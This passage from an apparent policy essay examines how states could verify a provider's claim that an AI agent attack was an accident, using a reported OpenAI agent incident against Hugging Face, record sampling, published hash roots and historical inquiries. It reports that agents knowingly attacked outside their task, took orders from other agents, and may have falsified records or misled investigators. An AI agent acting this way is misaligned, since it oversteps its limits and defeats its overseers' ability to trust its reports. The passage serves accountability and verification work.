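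OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems or question the main model, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model either, so a replay would have been impossible.

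Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, although many individual transcripts had small gaps.

Examiners in a dispute between states could use the same method, with the sample drawn from the victim's log. If a provider has withheld a share f of the relevant records, the chance that k random traces all succeed is

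(1 − f)^k.

A large omission is hard to hide. If 5 per cent of the records were missing, 100 traces would all succeed only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A single missing order among a million records would be much easier to hide, because a sample of 100 would include it only once in 10,000 tries. An order given inside the company might also leave no entry in the victim's log to sample.

The findings support OpenAI's account of the agents' instructions. The agents were instructed to use one specified software flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack on Hugging Face was outside the task. Many of them took assignments from other agents, so "nobody ordered it" is accurate only if it means that no person did. The seven questions did not include whether an outsider or a government had interfered with the test, a question that a foreign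 victim would have put near the top.

The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they acknowledge that they relied partly on the company's word and might have missed subtler falsification by the agents. They had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A rival government would be unlikely to accept that arrangement. It could use its own model, but the provider would then have to let a rival's software read its logs.

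OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. According to Wijk and colleagues, it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The terms seem reasonable for a voluntary inquiry that the investigators put together in a few weeks. In an inquiry between rival states, however, the accused state could not be allowed to decide what the examiners publish.

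### Why no independent body does this

The idea of a permanent body of examiners predates the AI incidents. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study funded by Microsoft, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Small teams would investigate major incidents at the victim's request, while other members looked for flaws in their conclusions. The accused could respond before publication. The consortium would then publish its findings with a level of confidence and any minority opinions.

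No government would belong to the consortium. Davis and colleagues argue that states often rely on evidence they won't share and make accusations for political purposes, and that they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. Leaving states out would also avoid having to negotiate a treaty. The consortium would have no power to punish anyone and would depend on its reputation.

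This design is weak for AI accidents because it relies mainly on data from the victim. The provider holds the evidence about whether anyone ordered the attack, and the consortium could not compel a company to hand it over. But a company that has had a real accident wants somebody credible to confirm it, so a body that accepted requests from the accused as well as the victim might get better access than RAND's consortium could expect in an ordinary hacking case.

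No attribution body of the kind RAND proposed has authority today. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, asked officials and experts why the RAND plan and similar ones from the Atlantic Council and Microsoft had stalled. Powerful states thought they could investigate well enough themselves, and they wanted to stay free to decide whom to accuse and how to respond. States had little reason to hand such judgements to a body they could not influence, especially when they could hire a private company to investigate. The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up in 2019, publishes information that helps others attribute attacks, but it is not the kind of body RAND proposed.

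A treaty could provide the missing authority, but The Strategist reports that Russia, China and many developing countries pushed unsuccessfully for a binding cyber treaty in the last UN working group. The UN Global Mechanism is a forum for discussion and does not investigate incidents.

A state that can investigate an incident itself may still need outside examiners to make its findings credible. In 2018 Britain concluded that Russia had used a nerve agent in Salisbury. It still asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to examine the poison, and the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of it. Shany and Schmitt observe that Britain did not need the technical help but wanted the result to be more credible. A state that claims an accident needs outside confirmation even more, since it is giving evidence about its own conduct.

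### Secrets on both sides

Companies will object that an inspection exposes trade secrets. For most of these checks, B needs the agent's instructions, actions and times, not details of how the firm trained the model. A Merkle tree lets the firm disclose the relevant records and keep the rest private. A replay requires the model itself, but the experts can watch it run on the firm's premises without taking a copy. The firm also needs to remove other customers' data to protect them, which takes time.

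Software flaws are harder to disclose, and A may withhold the details until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. If A immediately gives B a hash of the sensitive record, B can later check that A did not change the record during the delay.

B has secrets too. Its suspicion may rest on an intercepted conversation that it can't mention without losing the source. It can still examine A's records and privately compare them with what it knows. If the two conflict, B will have good reason to reject the claim, but it may be unable to tell its allies why. An outside body would not solve the problem, since B would be just as reluctant to show it the intercept.

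Each side may also distrust the other's companies. Officials in Beijing may regard an American provider as an arm of the US government, and officials in Washington may think the same of a Chinese one. A government that already holds the roots and can compare the company's records with its own logs doesn't have to trust the company much. Examiners from third countries could help with the remaining distrust. University of Washington researchers (2017) listed equitable geographic representation among the best practices for the attribution body they designed. Suitable experts can work together across this divide, at least on the law. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a joint report by European and Chinese experts published that December, compares the two sides' views.

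A claim of accident is hardest to check when the agent is military. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that where technical checks are not yet feasible, states can often rely on more access instead, such as physical inspections of data centres. A military is likely to refuse that access even when its claim is true. A can still halt the agent, match B's details and pay for the damage.

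States have occasionally gone further when the alternative was war. In October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission of inquiry, which Shany and Schmitt cite as an early case of outsiders with a mandate to assign blame. Its members were one admiral from each country and three from other navies. After about three months, they reported that no torpedo boats had been near the fishing fleet, and Russia paid compensation. The commission had to establish what the Russian crews had seen and done, which required little knowledge of how the ships worked. Investigators examining a military AI agent would need its instructions, which are more sensitive than testimony from a ship's crew.

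### Hours or weeks

Most of the times in this table are rough estimates, and all of them assume that A cooperates.

| Check | Time needed | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the agent at a minute B chooses | Minutes | The agent is still running and is doing no serious harm |
| Matching A's account with details B has held back | Hours, once A has found the session | Both sides have kept their logs |
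| Opening single records against an old root | Hours, once A has found the session | The provider published roots before the incident |
| Opening the whole session | Days | Staff remove other customers' data and hold back unrepaired flaws |
| Replaying the log | Days | The provider has kept the same model and software |
| Rerunning the task before observers | Days for common behaviour, weeks or longer for rare behaviour | The same, and enough computing power |
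| Outside examiners | Weeks or months | Both sides accept the examiners and their terms |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Governments could save some of that time by choosing the examiners and agreeing on their terms before any incident.

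Within the first day, then, B can often learn that the agent came from A and has stopped. Both would also be true if A had ordered the attack and was now disguising it. The only quick check that bears on whether A gave the order is to reveal the agent's instructions and compare them with a root published earlier, so A's companies would have to start publishing roots before any incident. No major AI provider is publicly known to send roots to a foreign government.
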